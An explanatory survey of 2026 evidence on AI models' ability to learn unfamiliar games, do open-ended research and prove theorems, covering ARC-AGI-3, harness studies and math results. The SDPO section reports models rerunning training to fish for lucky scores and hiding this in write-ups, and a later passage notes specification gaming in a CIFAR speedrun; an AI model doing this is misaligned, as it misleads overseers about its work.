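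At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Slowness alone doesn't explain these scores, because the foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, and an AI that finished every level at that limit would still score 4%. GPT-5.4 could learn Brainfuck well enough to solve nearly every problem, but it could hardly play a game that people learn in minutes.

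ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of these two slightly newer models and shows some of what went wrong. The models often noticed what a key did but did not work out how it could help them win. As in chess with reversed heuristics, what they had already learned also misled them, and they mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and scored zero.

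### From under 1% to 100%

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table lists only the Provider Adapter score for GPT-6 Astra, so the November scores may also depend on adapted harnesses.

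Between actions, the Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Neither harness gives the model hints about the games. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up keeps comparisons fair.

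ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the other harness. Since the games and the model were the same, the gap mostly reflects how well the model could retain what it had worked out, as people do from one move to the next. Poor retention is a weakness in an agent that has to work from its own notes, but it is different from an inability to discover rules.

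The number of actions Astra took is better evidence that it had gone beyond generic trial and error. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that tried one remedy after another would need far more. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for the objects in a game, the controls and its plans.

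However, Astra did a lot of thinking, which does not count as an action. Its 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human participant, before bonuses.

Smaller and cheaper models have not caught up. ARC Prize lists 5.8% for an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.6% for Inkling 2 Small. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle shows all its examples of a hidden rule at once, so inferring a rule from given examples is evidently easier than deciding what to try.

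### Whether similar games entered training

A model might do well at a game because it has practised on thousands of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, although nobody had told it the numbering. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could generate millions of similar tasks, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning.

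To make this harder, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games. Astra's 99.9% comes from private games, so it can't be the result of memorising solutions to the public ones. But the foundation tests commercial models through the developers' own servers, which creates a small risk that the private games leak, and developers could still train their models on imitations of the games.

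Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Schema* that models whose training data ended before the games' release score at most 30% in the basic harness. The models that did better are also newer, so outside researchers cannot tell whether they learned from games like these or are simply more capable.

Practice on similar games could teach an agent to press each key once, watch for a shrinking energy bar and expect a new rule on every level, even though it would not reveal the rules of a particular private game. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned similar habits in XLand, and it did best with rules like those it had practised on. If Astra's skill also came from such practice, it is partly a crystallized ability to learn small games and may be less useful in a system that works differently.

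### Writing the rules down as a program

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, also called Schema, around the idea of treating an unknown world as a program to be written. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It writes a program that predicts what the screen will show after each action.
2. The harness runs the program on every action so far and lists the wrong predictions, and the agent revises the program.
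3. The agent chooses a goal, such as finishing the level or testing an uncertain rule, and searches within the program for a sequence of actions that reaches it.
4. The harness carries out the sequence one action at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

On LS20's third level, for example, a program might predict that the orange symbol will stay orange when it touches the new marker. When the symbol turns blue instead, the harness stops the plan and the agent adds a rule about colour. The searches run inside the program, so they don't use any actions in the game.

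On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could also write programs and keep notes, and 99.2% in Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% in Claude Code and 86.1% in Schema. These scores are not comparable with Astra's on the private set, because the public games are easier and had been available for months. The difference between harnesses is still informative, because each model played the same games in both.

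Zeng and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the harness one at a time to see which mattered, running Opus 4.8 on the ten longest games. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with a prose description lowered the score to 58.8%. On one level, the agent with the prose description kept reconsidering how the pieces connected and took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 for the agent with the program. Removing the check against past actions lowered the score to 62.3%, and removing the search lowered it to 59.2%. No longer stopping when a prediction failed lowered it the most, to 52.4%.

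### Guesses that fit the evidence so far

A program can predict every past result correctly and still be wrong. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them propose other triples to work it out. Many guessed that the numbers went up by two and proposed triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fit, because the actual rule was that the numbers went up. People could discover their mistake only by trying a triple that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 5.

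Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in the game KA59. It finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleports the active character. The level could be won anyway, so winning seemed to confirm the assumption. The second level required the real rule, which involves matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered. Confirmation bias also persisted in the small agents that Xi and colleagues trained.

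Refuelling stations in LS20 can't be reused, but a program that assumes they can fits everything the agent has seen until it visits one twice. When Zeng and colleagues removed Schema's step-by-step comparison, Opus 4.8 made this assumption and continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction. Schema forces the agent to deal with contrary evidence once it appears, but the agent still has to decide whether to look for it.

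DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, includes a game similar to Wason's task. The agent asks whether strings of its choice obey a rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Across the 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra with a basic harness won 11 at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum effort. With Schema, it won 19 at medium effort and all 21 at maximum. Schema also reduced lives lost at medium effort from 96 to 34.

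These results suggest that the strongest models can often find a hidden rule and that prompt checking makes them more careful. The results are only indirect evidence of whether agents try to refute their own guesses, since an agent can win with questions that happen to expose its mistakes. A direct test would count how many of an agent's questions could have proved its current guess wrong.

### Lessons that carry over to the next task

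An agent may also learn something in one task and fail to use it in the next. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of simple games that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, the agent plays ten rounds of finding a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. The answer is always 592, 781 or 926. In each round, halving the range with every guess takes up to ten guesses, while an agent that has noticed the pattern needs at most three.

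Mittal and colleagues describe three ways in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed:

- **Neglect.** The models treated each game as a fresh start. Claude was still halving the range from the beginning in the ninth game.
- **Breakdown.** The models noticed a pattern but did not act on it. Gemini observed that all nine earlier answers lay between 1,461 and 2,278, then guessed 5,365.
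- **Miscalibration.** The models sometimes did worse when the researchers told them the pattern. In a word game, for example, they tried so hard to use it that they proposed words the game did not allow.

The neglect is partly excusable, since nobody had told the models that the games were related. Gemini's guess is harder to excuse, because it had the right abstraction but didn't benefit from it. It instead followed the routine of halving the range, which is normally the best way to find a number. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the same failures may be rarer now.

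Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning that rewarded its total score over ten related games. In number guessing, this raised the total from 2.23 to 5.78, compared with 3.36 after training on single games. When they trained the model on three kinds of game and tested it on a fourth, it scored an average of 14% more than the untrained model. But when number guessing was the held-out game, the model still did slightly worse in the last round than in the first, so some of the gain must have come from playing better in general and not from learning across the sequence.

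In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) store the lessons outside the model instead. Their system, HExA, uses one language model to experiment and another to compare successes with failures and write down what to do and what to avoid. The most relevant lessons go into the prompt for the next attempt. They tested it on Interphyre, a set of simulated physics puzzles where the agent can change a scene and watch what happens. One lesson about a catapult was that a low drop height gives the longest range, so the agent should start there and narrow down the height first. Another was to stop making small adjustments in a region where the results jump around.

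Models without stored lessons almost always failed on the two hardest kinds of puzzle. With HExA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 83% of new layouts of one kind and 96% of the other, and GPT-6 Astra solved 100% and 76%. Lessons from easier puzzles alone raised success with the catapult from 11% to 44%. A few measurements and a good record of them were enough for these puzzles, while general knowledge of physics was not, even for Astra. The agent could repeat its experiments freely, which would be harder with a real catapult.

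### Whether a scaffold turns abstraction into a routine

Schema and HExA both prescribe forming a model, testing it and revising it. This procedure does not depend on the subject, and a developer can write it down once, so it is a troubleshooting routine as defined here. If following it is enough to learn an unknown game, forming abstractions may be less special than Chollet's argument suggests.

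The experiments support part of this. Schema added about 40 points for models that already had tools, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use this ability. Much of what looked like a lack of fluid adaptation was therefore poor record-keeping, unchecked guesses and persistence with failed plans, all of which a routine can fix.

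But the agent still has to write the program itself, and when the harness rejects a rule that contradicts the evidence, the agent has to think of a better one. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 followed the same cycle in Schema and ended 13 points apart. In the programming experiment, written advice about the winning strategy barely helped weaker agents, and Haiku 4.5 could not use the strategy even when it had working code.

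More specific scaffolds can contain some of the missing ideas, but they help only where those ideas apply. Before the launch of *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

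Developers can also train a model to follow the cycle without a scaffold, and may already have done so. In a harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a small set of tools for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. Testing and revising may be a habit for such a model, but it still has to propose rules that fit a game it has never seen.

The games make this easier than many real problems would. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. A player can be sure that a solution exists, that ordinary people have found it within about 20 minutes, and that the screen will show when the level is over.

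## Research problems whose answer cannot be looked up

Unlike a game in ARC-AGI-3, a research problem has no known answer and may not have one at all. The evidence from 2026 seems contradictory. Agents did badly when researchers asked them to invent a training method or answer an open question in machine learning, but in the same months AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

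### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a problem that people had solved too recently for the solution to be in the models' training data. The human solution, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results until they succeeded or gave up.

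Epoch measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a technique that scored 51.5 would achieve 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15%, seemingly by copying earlier methods. Its share was 35% by a more generous calculation, but Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time because Sol's technique made training much slower. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

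Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so each repeat gave them another chance at a lucky score. If a technique does nothing and the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The habit of trying again, which helps when a server is busy, can produce a false success when scores are noisy.

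Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but dropped it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

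This makes the experiment harder to interpret as evidence about fluid adaptation. Fable 5 and Sol did not produce an idea as good as SDPO, but other attempts fell short even with the idea, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain the results. Fable 5.1 listed a working answer but then rejected it. Epoch has also used only one human discovery so far, and another might have suited the models better.

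### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions with no target score. The agents got the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test with it in a different harness.

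Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on their own answer may undervalue a different one. The finding that agents did all the engineering also seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that models struggled to make a known method work, but "engineering" can mean either getting code to run or working out why a result is disappointing. An agent can tell quickly whether its code runs. It is much harder to tell whether a disappointing result means the idea is bad, the code contains a subtle mistake, or the experiment was too small to show anything. An agent can therefore be good at getting code to run and still drop the right idea, as Fable 5.1 did.

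GPT-5.6 Sol does well at similar work when the method already exists. According to The Decoder, it carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from fairly vague instructions. In Epoch's test, however, Sol could not invent a much better method for this kind of training.

### Choosing experiments and delegating tasks

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick promising questions and informative experiments. *TastyBench* argues that taste multiplies the value of computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from each run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to taste in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so differences in programming skill did not affect the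 comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43 GPU-hours where the best human attempt would need 100. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, models matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months before they reached Opus 5.5's level.

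This is the best evidence that agents can do more in research than work through a checklist, since choosing an informative experiment requires some idea of what each possible result would mean. It does not contradict Epoch's result, which came from other models and a different kind of task. An agent could be excellent at finding out which of several ideas works and still not produce the idea a field needs. But choosing informative experiments is closely related to the skill Fable 5.1 lacked when it abandoned SDPO, so repeating Epoch's test with newer models might give a different result.

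OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on its own researchers' daily work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain this difference, because people can test code that serves models. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the figures probably exclude much of the work they consider hopeless for an agent.

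Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that agents needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Kahn also reports that some OpenAI teams had ended their office hours for troubleshooting help because agents now do that work. In September, OpenAI was calling its system a research "intern" that carries out well-defined tasks while people set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

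This division of labour can speed up research a great deal. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution. So agents can matter in research without inventing something like SDPO, as long as people or a few exceptional runs supply the new ideas.

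### The wave of proofs

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can supply new ideas itself. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any one year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

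djbinder found that counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers or all shapes, and a computer can look for one by quickly generating and testing candidates, like trying combinations on a safe. Most of the AI results were instead arguments that had to cover every case, which suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples.

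OpenAI's release of 6 October shows a similar pattern. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave an unreleased model 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 78 (21%) were counterexamples. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof verified by Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

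### Whether the proofs came from search or insight

A model with a reliable checker can succeed even if it is wrong very often. OpenAI's model produced no publishable result on more than 90% of its problems, but this did no harm because people could set the failures aside. The proofs could therefore come from a very large search that uses the checker to pick out rare successes. A surgeon or a manager cannot work this way, because their mistakes do harm.

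The simplest form of this explanation cannot be right, however. If a proof takes ten steps and each step could use any of 1,000 known techniques, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took only 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and cost between $100 and $1,000. Even 20 million tokens would cover almost none of the 10³⁰ sequences. If the model could narrow each step to the two most promising techniques, only 1,024 sequences would remain, with almost 20,000 tokens available to try each. The checker can confirm the right sequence, but it cannot narrow the choices.

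A model could have learned from the many proofs in its training data how to narrow the choices, and the ability would then be largely crystallized. Some of the results do look like skilful combinations of known ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as problems can be, though he still called the solutions "deeply creative".

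The model also proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without proving the whole hypothesis. (This proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing than the others.)

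OpenAI's model also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof doesn't need the formula, so the model had to find a different approach that would work, which takes more than choosing the next step in a familiar one.

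If fluid adaptation means forming a new model of a situation, these proofs are good evidence of it. An agent needs a new view of a problem to recognise that a tool from the unrelated field of ergodic theory fits it, even if the tool is old. Human mathematicians also reuse a few tricks, as Sauer points out, and people still credit them with insight. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) goes further and credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to absorb.

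The psychologist Donald Campbell theorized that knowledge grows through blind variation and the selection of what works. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that reinforcement learning from checkable rewards is a real process of this kind. On this view, a result that came from trial and selection is no less of a discovery. But a system that rarely produces a good variation could do useful work only where attempts take almost no time or resources.

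Evidence of a new concept would be more convincing than a new proof. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. A model that introduced a definition that made ten other problems easier would have formed an abstraction in the usual sense. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the result on the zeta function, but using a theorem is different from using a new concept.

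A developer could test this directly by removing a technique, such as Sauer's, from the training data, along with everything that depends on it. If the model reinvented the technique when a problem needed it, that would rule out recall. Epoch's experiment with SDPO was similar, but relied on the training data's cutoff date to exclude the solution. Counting failed attempts would also help. If the model usually finds the key idea within a few tries, it needs little search, whereas one success in thousands would suggest that the result depended heavily on the checker. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot count the failures for the rest.

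It would also help to test the same model on problems in a field without a proof checker. If TsviBT's objection to Tyre is right, and success at technical work is little evidence of ability in other fields, the model should do much worse there. The existing results cannot settle this, because the proofs came from internal models and the failures in Epoch's test came from public ones.

### How fast, cheap and reliable the feedback is

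Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence of a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest public ones, on its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

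It is less certain whether the gap is growing. Thirty-two famous problems were solved in six months, and nothing comparable has happened in open-ended work, which suggests that it is. But agents' efficiency in *TasteVal* has been doubling every three months, and in METR's 2025 data, success rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. To show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to track the same models on both kinds of work over time, using tasks hard enough that scores stay below the maximum.

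One reason to expect agents to do worse on open-ended work is that developers can give them far more practice at work that a program can score. Agents also have less to guide them during open-ended work, because no grader gives them reliable feedback.

Fable 5's results on two tasks illustrate the difference. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single GPU as fast as possible. The score is the training time, and an agent can test a change almost immediately. Fable 5 set a new record, although it also exploited gaps in the rules. The same model achieved no improvement on Epoch's task, which was also about improving a training process but gave slower and noisier feedback.

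Lean gives the same result every time it checks a proof, but a training method's score can vary from run to run. Suppose a trial run of a new method takes 100 GPU-hours and scores have a standard deviation of about one point. To detect a real improvement of one point, an agent needs about eight runs of the old method and eight of the new one, and even then the expected difference is only twice its standard error. Epoch's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would cover eight baseline runs and eight runs for each of two new ideas. An agent that wanted to try 30 ideas would have to judge each from a single run, and would often keep a useless idea or discard a good one.

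Even experts cannot answer some questions reliably. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark asks which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Researchers initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and the removal of doubtful cases left 92 comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that people agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the labels 60% of the time at maximum effort. An agent could get a quick answer by asking one researcher which proposal to pursue, but it could not rely on that answer.

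Feedback is hard to use when it looks precise but comes from a faulty instrument. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes such a test in the newsletter *Import AI*. An agent has to work out how a sample of unknown material conducts heat. It gets a simulator and the results of one heating experiment, and it can run four more. It then has to state how certain it is and predict a measurement it cannot make. In some versions, nobody tells the agent that the simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides or a glued joint inside the sample.

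An agent that only adjusts the simulator's settings cannot find the true cause, however many tests it runs, because the simulator omits it. The agent has to notice that no setting explains the data and propose something outside the simulator. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings, while the Claude 5.5 models managed it only with the most reasoning. Physics textbooks cover radiation and heat loss, so the agents could recall the missing explanation once they knew to look for one. But they had only four experiments and no error message to indicate that an explanation was missing.
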